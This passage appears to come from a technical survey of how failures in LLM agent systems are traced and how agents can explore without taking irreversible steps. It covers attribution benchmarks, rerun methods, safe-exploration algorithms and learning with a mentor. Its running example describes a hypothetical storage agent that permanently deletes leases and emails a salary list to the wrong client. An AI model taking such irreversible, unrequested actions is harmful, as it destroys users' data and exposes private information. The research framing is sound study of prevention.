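Accuracy on Who&When has risen a lot since then. AgenTracer trained a small model for the task on more than 2,000 failed runs. It labelled some by correcting failed runs and made others by inserting an error into a successful run. Part of the model's training reward depended on how close its guess was to the right step. With the published settings, a guess one step off gets 61% of that part, and a guess three steps off gets 1%.

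*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses *downstream contamination*, in which late symptoms look worse than their early causes. Its method, SOAP, first gives each step an error score based on a language model's internal representation of that step. It then passes part of each late step's score back to the earlier steps it relied on, as indicated by the model's attention weights. This second stage raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short Who&When logs, but made almost no difference on the larger CORRECT-Error benchmark (61.4% and 61.8%).

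In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models to name the failing step. The table shows the models' step accuracy on Who&When, in percent.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of the three methods (2025) | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| AgenTracer (2025) | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| SOAP (October 2026) | 47.6 | 34.5 |
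| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly (October 2026) | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly (October 2026) | 46.0 | 39.3 |

Small differences mean little because the papers tested on different parts of the dataset. The last two figures for long logs correspond to 10 and 11 correct answers out of 28. But accuracy has clearly improved, roughly tripling on the short logs and quadrupling on the long ones, and general models now do about as well as specialised methods.

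Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 7B. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model itself found it in at most 14.3% when asked. They conclude that the model contains the information but doesn't use it in its answers. However, the classifier was trained on labelled logs, so part of its lead may come from learning where errors usually fall in this dataset.

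Other benchmarks use different logs, and some label a different error. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) labels 170 failed runs with the first failure from which the agent did not recover. In one run that also appears in Who&When, the agents recovered from the error that Who&When marks as decisive and failed only after a later one.

The AgentRx method derives checkable rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools, the company's policies and the run so far. For example, when a shop's agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, AgentRx recounted them in the data the agent had received. A language model then reads the log together with a list of the broken rules.

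These are the best step accuracies that Barke and colleagues and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report for their own methods, sorted by the length of the logs:

| Benchmark | Logs | Median steps | Step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx, cloud incidents | 42 | 3 | 82.5 |
| CORRECT-Error | 2,226 | 9 | 64.7 |
| AgentRx, mixed sample | 45 | 10 | 61.5 |
| TraceElephant, generated systems | 85 | 13 | 42.6 |
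| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 91 | 28 | 30.4 |
| AgentRx, Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 36.4 |
| AgentRx, retail service | 39 | 36 | 42.7 |

A random guess among three steps is right a third of the time, so the 82.5% is less impressive than it looks. In every benchmark whose median log is longer than ten steps, the best method picks the wrong step in more than half of the logs.

A broken rule can also be a late symptom of an earlier mistake. In one run, the coordinating agent planned on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a content filter that blocked the run at step 51.

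### Experts disagree about the right answer

Uncertain labels partly explain the low accuracy. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations before they discussed them. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of the logs and found the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own fatal error. In five, it was unclear which agent was at fault, for instance when one agent told another to click a button that didn't exist and the second clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers could see no clear error at the marked step.

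GPT-5 found the marked step in 53% of the logs with reliable labels and in 7% of the others. A developer who saw only the overall figure, about 31%, would underestimate the model.

Sometimes the agent's decisions are not to blame for a failure. In a third of the failed retail runs that Barke and colleagues labelled, the critical problem was that the agent lacked information about what the user wanted. In a fifth of the Magentic-One runs, it was a safety filter or an access restriction. Correcting the agent's policy would be the wrong response to many of these failures.

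### When one correction is not enough

The definition of a decisive error works best when a run contains one serious mistake. Suppose instead that the storage agent lets the backup lapse at step 4 and permanently deletes the leases at step 8. Correcting either error would save the leases, so both steps are decisive, but the rule of choosing the earliest one assigns all the blame to step 4.

Suppose the agent deletes the leases at step 4 and the tenant register at step 8, and the company needs both. Correcting only one deletion still leaves a failed run, so the run has no decisive error under the definition.

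*Causal Agent Replay* handles interacting steps with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each error's share is the improvement that correcting it adds, averaged over every order in which the errors could be corrected. In both examples, each error gets half of the blame. These shares seem fair, but they don't show that one fix is enough in the first example while the second needs two.

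The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, or almost seven per run. A run with seven failures has 128 possible combinations of corrections, and each combination needs several reruns.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the problem by using failed runs in which the decisive step is known. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted a single error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. But a method that finds one artificial error in an otherwise sound run may do worse on a natural failure with seven errors.

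### Rerunning a failure

Reading a log gives developers a hypothesis about which decision caused a failure. To test it, they have to restore the situation just before the suspected error, correct the error and let the agent continue. This requires saving the agent's state before anything goes wrong. Ma and colleagues could not run such tests on the published Who&When logs, which contain the agents' messages but not the state needed for a rerun. They had to collect new failures with a system that saves its state at every step.

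Even a saved state may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states in a test environment where tools fail at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determines when a tool fails. Adding that position made the copies match the original in all 24 states.

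The final result of the task was the same in every case, so the flaw did little damage here. But a developer who only compares copies with each other could easily miss it, because the copies agree perfectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier step test the claim by rerunning the agent, and report how closely an unedited rerun matches the original. None of the methods they reviewed, including DoVer and *Causal Agent Replay*, reports such a figure.

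They also point out that correcting an agent's history does not undo an error's effects outside the agent. If developers change the history to say "kept the folder" but the folder is gone, the agent is in a situation that could never have occurred. The developers have to start the rerun before the deletion or repair the storage as well as the history. The state an agent inherits can greatly affect its performance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test called ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the testers restored a correct version before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work.

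After an irreversible failure, developers usually lack the full state they need to rerun the agent. To rerun the storage agent from step 3, they need the storage as it was at step 3. If they had a complete copy, they could restore the leases from it, and the loss would not be irreversible. Without one, they have to rebuild the situation from the log. That may be enough to test this decision, because the agent relied only on a folder name, which the developers can reproduce by creating an empty folder called "scans_tmp" in a sandbox. It would not be enough if the harm came from a client's reaction to an email, because the developers can't reproduce that reaction.

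Reruns also take time. Testing each step of a 50-step log with three reruns from that step to the end takes about 3,800 agent steps. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai et al., 2026) reduces this by first running the same task until it succeeds, then testing only the places where the successful and failed runs diverge. If the agent succeeds one time in five, finding a successful run takes five attempts on average, or 250 steps. This is worthwhile in a sandbox, but outside one each failed attempt could do new damage. The method is also useless for a task that the agent never completes.

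All these benchmarks start with a run that is known to have failed. When a failure surfaces weeks later, people first have to find the run that caused it. If a file is missing, searching the logs for its name may be enough, but a gradual problem, such as a falling number of repeat customers, is much harder to trace. The log must also still exist. Huo and colleagues advise companies to keep logs for at least the length of an agent's rollout. For late failures, the minimum should be the longest plausible detection delay, which may be much longer than the rollout.

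### What a located error is good for

Once the administrator knows that the storage agent went wrong at step 3, they can label that state "open the folder first" and add the label to the training data. The developers can add a rule that the agent must not discard a folder it has not opened. They can also change the system, for example by making it keep deleted files for longer.

A label is useful only if it marks the right step. The best accuracy for long Who&When logs is about 39%. At that rate, about 61 out of 100 automatic labels would mark the wrong step, and training on them could teach the agent to avoid harmless actions. Zhu, Lai and colleagues therefore train their error-locating model only on cases where a rerun with the correction succeeded.

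Rules and system changes can tolerate more mistakes in tracing failures, because they can be based on patterns across many failures. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures, although they were usually wrong about the exact step that caused a failure.

DoVer provides some of the most direct evidence on repairs. It identifies a possible error in each attempt within a failed run, edits the plan or an instruction at that point, and reruns the agents three times from there. This turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on the Who&When tasks, 28% on easier questions of the same kind and 49% on mathematics problems. Two established methods that revise the answer only after a run ends repaired none of the 26 failed runs they were tested on. This suggests that where a correction is made matters, although some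 of DoVer's reruns might have succeeded without any edit.

Of 99 proposed errors in one set of Who&When tasks, the reruns confirmed 16, partly confirmed 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the corrected instruction. One agent was told to jump to the end of a web page but had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added the tool and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases. In those cases, the researchers had used the log to find a missing ability, which relabelling the error would not have supplied.

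Feedback from AgenTracer improved the results of three multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2% over repeated rounds of problem solving. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, a tool that changes the system itself. It locates the faulty component of an automated workflow and edits its instructions, settings or connections, and the edits stay in place for later runs. FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of the failures collected from three commercial platforms, at least 11.9 percentage points more than other repair methods.

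These figures mostly show how many known failures a repair can fix, not how many new ones it prevents. An agent can retry a search for a web page, but once leases are gone, it can't go back and keep them. Zhu, Lai and colleagues come closer to prevention. When their system has low confidence in its reasoning on a new problem, the trained model points out the likely error and the system tries again before answering. They report consistent gains in mathematics and coding. This works because a draft solution affects nothing else and can be discarded, whereas a storage agent may already have emptied the trash by the time it reviews its work.

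Lessons that an agent carries over to new tasks would help more, but Huo and colleagues warn that such lessons can be wrong or contradict each other, and consider the quality of a growing collection an open problem. Late failures also make lessons slow to evaluate. If an error takes 60 days to surface, developers must wait at least 60 days before a fall in complaints can be evidence that the repair worked. In the meantime, they can rebuild the failed case in a sandbox and require every new version of the agent to pass it.

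## How can an agent explore without entering states it cannot leave?

Tracing a failure improves later runs, but only after the failure has done harm. An agent that learns by trial and error keeps causing such harm because it has to *explore*, or try actions whose results it can't yet predict. Developers can limit the harm by letting the agent explore only where it can get back to a known safe set of states through other safe states, a property called *returnability*.

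### The assumption that every mistake can be reversed

An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can reach any state from any other. A storage system in which the agent can only move files between folders is ergodic, since the agent can turn any arrangement into any other. Adding a command that permanently deletes files makes the system non-ergodic.

Many exploration algorithms make unfamiliar actions attractive. R-MAX, a standard example, adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to every action whose results the agent doesn't know well, so the agent keeps trying new actions until it has little left to learn. In an ergodic environment, the agent can always get back from a bad move and loses only time, and the proofs that such algorithms learn efficiently rely on this. In a non-ergodic environment, the bonus also encourages the agent to try actions it can't undo, such as emptying the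 trash. If the agent gets stuck, it can't learn about the rest of its environment, so the efficiency guarantee fails. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) criticize researchers for presenting ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practice.

### Getting home with probability δ

Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that someone recalls the agent at time T. A return policy then takes over and tries to reach the home state s₀. The exploring policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

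P(the return policy reaches s₀ from s_T) ≥ δ

This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. The method doesn't require δ = 1, because almost any system can break after an unlucky enough series of events.

When errors surface late, the guarantee is of little use unless T is at least as long as people may take to notice a problem. In the storage run where the agent put the leases in the trash at step 7 and emptied the trash at step 13, a return policy could restore the leases after a recall at step 12 but not after one at step 40.

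The agent also has to know how to get back. Suppose one of two commands restores an archive and the other erases it, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A way back exists, but any return policy will choose the wrong command half the time.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient general method. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning 3SAT, a standard hard logic problem, into a map. The way home leads through a series of checkpoints with three gates each, and whether a gate is open depends on whether a certain statement is true. The same statement can control gates at many checkpoints. Deciding whether some combination of true and false statements leaves a path home is equivalent to solving the 3SAT problem.

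They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It replaces the many possible environments with their average and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain. Without the penalty, averaging would hide permanent obstacles. Say there is an 80% chance that a restore command always works and a 20% chance that it never does. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying seems certain to succeed. The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the estimated chance of return, v, becomes

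v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v, which gives v = 0.6

The true chance is 0.8. The estimate is never too high, so every policy that passes is δ-safe, but the agent also rejects some safe policies. The algorithm first computes the best return policy, then the most informative exploring policy that meets the condition. It takes one step and plans again with what it has learned.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a simulated rover, using terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter craters that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much it learned in 15,000 steps, measured as the fall in the entropy (roughly, the uncertainty) of its height map.

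| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as it did under even the most cautious setting. Averaging without the penalty did as badly as having no constraint. Among the constrained settings, though, more caution meant less learning, and the rover learned almost five times as much at 0.70 as at 0.98.

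The safety level is also weaker than it sounds, because the algorithm treats the rover's current position as the new home each time it plans again. The rover can therefore take the permitted risk repeatedly, and its chance of getting through fifty independent 2% risks would be 36%.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, separate the question of whether a state is harmful from whether the agent can leave it. Their agent knows where every action leads. What it doesn't know is each state's safety value, which must not fall below a threshold h. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a small set of states known to be safe and extends it as follows:

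1. It infers the safety of unvisited states from nearby ones. A statistical model called a Gaussian process gives a range of plausible safety values for each state. If l is the lower end of that range for a known safe state, and safety can change by at most L per metre, then a state d metres away is safe if l − Ld ≥ h. With l = 0.6, L = 0.2 and h = 0, everything within three metres is safe.
2. It keeps only the states that the agent can reach from the current set in one step.
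3. It keeps only the states from which the agent can return. To find them, it begins with the current set, adds every safe state from which one action leads into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. States that pass all three tests join the set. The agent then takes a safe path to the most uncertain state that could help to extend the set further, measures its safety and starts again.

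Suppose the storage agent can sort an archive by date (state A) or by tenant (state B) and switch freely between the two. From B, it can convert the archive to a new file format (C), and in that format it can again switch between two sort orders (C and D). No tool converts the files back:

A ⇄ B → C ⇄ D

All four states are harmless, and we assume the agent has already established this. It starts with the set {A}, and the first round adds B. This is the second round:

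| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In {A, B} or one step from it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can return to {A, B} | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| In the new set | Yes | Yes | No | No |

C leads only to D, and D only to C, so an agent that enters either one cannot return to A or B. The set remains {A, B} however long the agent explores, even though every file would be readable in C and D. An agent that started in C would explore C and D and never reach A or B.

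The guarantee is that, with high probability, the agent visits no unsafe state and finds every state that it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy. It doesn't cover safe states outside that set. The method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar limit, because it can't reach safe regions that are disconnected from its starting point.

In a Mars simulation with a steep hill and a crater, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version without the return test soon got stuck, and a version without the safety test eventually tried a dangerous slope. The researchers used narrower confidence ranges than their theorem requires. They meant these narrower ranges to protect each step, but not the whole run.

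Later work relaxes some of the method's requirements. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) check only states that matter for a given goal, and on Mars terrain they needed 30% as many measurements to find a first safe path. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends safe exploration to actions with random results. More recent work, such as *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), still uses the operators for reaching and returning.

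The first step is the hardest to apply to software. The ground a metre away usually has a similar slope, but the commands for moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently may differ by only one option.

The return test excludes C and D, arguably for no good reason. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes an alternative, *persistent safety*, which accepts any state from which the agent can avoid violations forever. This would admit C and D, but also a storage system without the leases, unless somebody had specified that losing a lease is a violation. The return test protects the leases without such a rule, provided that the state records whether they exist. I therefore think the return test is the better default where nobody can list every possible harm, even though it sometimes forbids harmless changes.

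### Learning what can be undone

SafeMDP requires knowledge of where actions lead, which developers often can't provide. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) instead trains two policies together, one to do the task and one to reset the environment afterwards. Before each action, the algorithm estimates how well the reset policy would do after it. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over, and if its attempts fail, a person has to reset the environment.

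On a simulated pushing task, this halved the number of manual resets without reducing the final reward. For a simulated robot running near a cliff, it cut manual resets to about a tenth. But Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. An agent learning on the company's real storage would therefore have to lose a folder before it could learn to avoid losing more.

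In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed learning reversibility from the order of events. They train a model to predict which of two moments in a recorded run came first. If two events always occur in the same order, as when a vase is whole and then broken, there is probably no way back from the second to the first. This method requires no labels, but *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that it considers only a fixed time window, so it can miss longer ways back.

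Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, identify another weakness. Once an object has fallen off a table and lies still on the floor, the recording looks the same forwards and backwards, so the order of events can't show whether the object is out of reach or merely at rest.

They also built simulated tasks with traps of adjustable size. In a navigation task with the largest trap, agents using Leave No Trace and similar methods ended almost every run trapped. In an otherwise identical task where the agents could escape the obstacle, they were never trapped. Shaik and Venkataraman then added a learned estimate of whether the agent can return, which overrides the agent when a return looks unlikely. With the trap at a quarter of its full setting, the override reduced the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero, but at three quarters the share fell only from 89% to 88%.

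Good predictions don't help if they come too late. In another test, a cube was sliding towards the edge of a table. The learned estimate predicted falls very accurately, but the robot arm couldn't get in front of the cube to stop it. Even an override that used the simulator's true answers instead of the estimate prevented almost none of the falls.

### Exploring where the agent can recover

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, use recoverability to decide which unknown states are worth visiting. Their method, RECON, trains a policy to imitate an expert with the help of a learned world model. A cautious main policy does the task, while a separate explorer collects data that improves the model. The explorer's reward for each step is

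D + 10 × U × G

D measures how much the step resembles the expert's behaviour, and U measures how much several versions of the world model differ in their predictions of what happens next. G estimates whether the main policy could recover. It is calculated by using the world model to simulate five steps of the main policy from the state the explorer would reach, and checking whether the behaviour becomes expert-like again. If two states are equally uncertain but G is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, the first gets nine times the bonus. The explorer controls 150 steps of a 500-step run.

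Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, an earlier method that trains the same kind of main policy without an explorer. These are four of the eight simulated tasks:

| Task | Success with CMIL | Success with RECON |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 41% | 100% |
| Closing a tap | 30% | 70% |
| Opening a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Pressing a handle | 75% | 70% |

Each task had only three training runs, so the small differences mean little, but the gains on the first two tasks are large. When the researchers removed G from the reward, the explorer still helped early on but did worse later, most clearly in the maze and on a walking task. This suggests the benefit doesn't come only from exploring more.

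RECON measures whether the *learner* can recover, while DAgger's recovery cost depends on the expert. But RECON doesn't guarantee safety. A low G removes the bonus for entering a trap without preventing the agent from entering it, and a five-step simulation can't show that deleting a spreadsheet will make payroll fail 33 steps later.

### What counts as coming back?

Whether an action passes a return test depends on what the developers include in the state. Suppose the storage agent emails a salary list to the wrong client and then goes back to the folder it started from. If the state consists only of the folder tree, the agent has returned to its starting state, so the email passes. If the state also includes what the client knows, the email fails, because no action leads back to the starting state.

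Eysenbach and colleagues point out that real robots have to judge from their sensors whether a reset has worked. They remark that if nobody can distinguish the final state from the original one, the robot has succeeded in leaving no trace. This is wrong for hidden errors, because the client still has the salary list even if the agent can't see that.

Including everything in the state doesn't work either, because every action adds a line to the activity log and the agent could never return exactly to an earlier state. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a simple example in which an agent can push a box aside and push it back, but ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to where it started. Developers therefore have to decide which differences between states matter.

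Developers of software agents can label each tool by how reversible its effects are. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls from 0 to 1. A call with an exact inverse can score up to 1. If the agent can only compensate for a call, the score is lower when something is lost. A call with an external side effect scores 0, so if the developers classify sending an email that way, it scores 0 even when the agent leaves the folders tidy. Waghmare and Sufi likewise include disclosure in the declaration that describes each tool. But such labels can miss effects that depend on the situation, as when the agent moves a file into a shared folder.

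### Tasks that need a one-way step

An agent that may only take reversible actions can't send an invoice, publish a report or permanently free up disk space. Strict avoidance can also keep an agent from reaching its goal. In Shaik and Venkataraman's navigation task, an override with exact information about which states were traps kept the agent out of all of them, but at the two largest settings the agent never reached its goal, although a path existed.

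Accepting some risk, with δ below 1, helps when the agent is unsure whether it can return. It doesn't help when return is certainly impossible, as when a plan is sure to send the email before the recall and so leaves the agent no chance of getting home. A single δ also treats a routine invoice and a lost lease as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their method, which doesn't distinguish breaking a wine glass from pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of failure its own penalty, but somebody must set those penalties in advance.

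Another solution is to change the home, the set of states to which the agent must be able to return. If the administrator decides that the company can accept the new file format, the agent converts the archive once and {C, D} becomes the new home. This opens up a whole region for exploration, but the administrator has to know enough about C and D to make the decision.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changes to the tools or the workflow, not a better model or planner, can make an irreversible action easier to undo. By its formula, if 90% of a task's actions can be freely undone, a run of 50 actions contains on average at least five that can't. One of its suggestions is to postpone irreversible steps. For example, the storage agent could leave its emails until the end of the job, and the mail system could hold them for another hour. This would give people time to catch errors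 that surface quickly, but not those that take three weeks to surface, and few customers would wait three weeks for an email.

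## Can an agent that does not know which actions are irreversible learn safely by asking for help?

An agent can avoid or postpone an irreversible step only if it recognises the step beforehand. Suppose the storage agent finds two undocumented commands, A and B. One compresses the whole archive without loss, saving the company money from then on, and the other corrupts it. Neither command can be undone, and the agent can't tell which is which. This is a version of the "Heaven or Hell" problem mentioned earlier.

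Without help, no agent can reliably choose between two irreversible commands if it doesn't know where each one leads. Suppose one command leads permanently to Heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, and the other to Hell, where it is 0. Compare two worlds that differ only in which command leads where. An agent that chooses command A with probability p goes to Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so in that world the agent loses, on average, at least half the reward it could have received after the first step. It can't learn from experience which command to choose, because trying either one is irreversible. If it is also allowed to choose neither, it can stay safe that way, but it never gets Heaven's reward. An agent that takes only actions it can return from would have to choose neither, since it can't leave Heaven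 either.

Asking one question of someone who knows the commands solves the problem. The agent can ask this expert, called the *mentor*, before it acts, so the answer can prevent the harm, whereas DAgger's labels come after the action. The agent decides when to ask, so the mentor doesn't have to vet every step, but it must decide without knowing which actions are dangerous.

### Regret against the mentor's own run

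Theorists measure learning by *regret*, the reward that an agent missed compared with some other policy. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor. Both start in the same state and do separate runs of T steps, and the regret is

mentor's average total reward − agent's average total reward

If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, they earn the same reward in the first step, and the mentor earns 1 more in every later step. The agent's regret over T steps is therefore T − 1, or 49 in a run of 50 steps.

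Many earlier analyses instead measure how much better another policy would have done in the states the agent reached. An agent in Hell earns nothing, but neither would the mentor, so by this measure the agent has no regret there, even though it has lost all future reward. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed to do well by such a measure in sufficiently general environments explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they encounter.

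Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts. *Action-based regret* is what the agent loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states it reaches. The older measure counts only this part. *State-based regret* is what the agent loses because those states are worse than the ones the mentor would have reached. In the example, action-based regret is 0 and state-based regret is 49. In the storage run, once the agent had emptied the trash at step 13, the administrator could have done no better than the agent did, so the loss from step 14 onwards is entirely state-based.

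### A few questions are not enough in general

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an earlier paper, has the narrower goal of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is its chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. Small risks add up over a long run, as in the earlier 100-step example, so a low average risk isn't enough. The paper therefore requires the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the planned length of the run grows.

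The first result is that, in the worst case, the chance of catastrophe approaches 100% if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and learning it doesn't help the agent in any other section. If there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, it never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections. In those it can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. With the largest risks that the construction allows, a wrong guess causes catastrophe only once in 40,000 times on average. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

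The agent escapes this result if the mentor's policy comes from a set of rules that is simple enough to learn. The 2024 paper gives two conditions, and either is sufficient:

- **The set has a finite VC dimension, and the situations are "smooth".** For rules with two possible answers, the VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a rule for every combination of answers. "Archive every document older than some cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff archives the newer of two documents and keeps the older. Smooth means that the environment can't concentrate its probability on a few awkward cases.
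- **The set has a finite Littlestone dimension.** This is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the situations can force on the best possible learner. The cutoff rule fails this condition, because the opponent can keep choosing documents whose age lies in the range that the learner hasn't yet settled.

In both cases, the agent must know the set of candidate rules in advance. It doesn't have to know which actions are irreversible.

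### Ask when nothing similar has come up before

The agent also needs a way to apply an old answer to a new situation. Both papers assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as safe in a similar state. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and πᵐ is the mentor's policy, the assumption is

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

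The left side is the difference between using the right answer for s and using the answer for s′ instead. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, using the answer for s′ adds at most one percentage point of risk.

The agent then works like this:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. It gives more weight to candidate policies that fit the mentor's answers, and it asks at random in a small share of steps to collect such answers.
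2. The agent looks for the most similar state in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the *same* action.
3. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor would do.

If the agent proposes deleting a file, it needs a similar file that the administrator deleted. Similar files that the administrator archived don't count, even if there are a hundred of them. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits the added risk of each mistake to Lε.

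The proof assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In their example, if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray would not be similar to a 3 mm one in the relevant sense, even though the sizes are close. The storage agent might likewise treat "scans_tmp" and "scans_tmp2" as almost identical, even though one holds duplicates and the other holds the only signed leases. It would then delete the leases without asking.

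### Three reductions

The 2025 paper goes further and shows that an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in an environment with irreversible actions. It shows this using three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. The easiest problem has no lasting mistakes, and the learner sees the right answer after every step. The first reduction lets it ask at random instead, k times on average in T steps. If the learner makes R mistakes over k answers, it makes at most about (T/k) × R over the whole run.
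2. The second adds the similarity check. Each remaining mistake now adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.
3. The third shows that the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times this total.

The third reduction holds even though an agent could avoid catastrophe in many environments by doing nothing. The agent never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour has to be safe under every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Under some of these definitions, ending up in different states from the mentor is a catastrophe, so a safe agent must stay close to the mentor's run and therefore earns about as much as the mentor.

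The final theorem sets k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most

T × ε × T/k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

and the number of questions grows at the same rate. The exponent is always below 1, so average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero. The agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

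### What each dimension costs

"Gradually" can be very slow. The table divides the rate by T.

| Dimensions (n) | Average regret, and share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until both fall to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 billion |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10³³ |

An agent that asks for help on 53% of its steps is hardly self-sufficient. It asks this often because its questions have to cover the space of possible states. If the questions are spaced 0.1 apart, a line of length 1 takes about ten, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about ten billion. A description of a file, its owner, its history and its uses would have far more than ten dimensions.

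The omitted factors weaken the guarantee further. The logarithm alone is about 14 at a million steps, which would raise the 3% for regret to 44% and the 53% to more than 100%, a bound that rules nothing out. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent could do much better. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect a starting set of recorded data to help a lot, since the agent would no longer need to cover the whole space with questions. The cliff example in the analysis of DAgger also supports starting with recordings and adding interaction afterwards.

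### Agents that keep a list of possible worlds

The agents in two earlier approaches start with a list of hypotheses about how the world works and update their beliefs as evidence comes in. Neither approach uses distances between states.

In Kosoy's version, the agent can *delegate* a step to an advisor, which acts in its place. The advisor can be mediocre but must be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor. The agent picks a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for it, but takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis.

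Suppose that under one remaining hypothesis the administrator would never run command A, and the agent delegates to the administrator. If the administrator then runs A, the agent can reject that hypothesis. It also knows that A is safe in that state, because a sane advisor doesn't enter traps. The agent can work out the best plan itself, so it can end up performing better than its advisor, which Plaut's guarantee doesn't cover.

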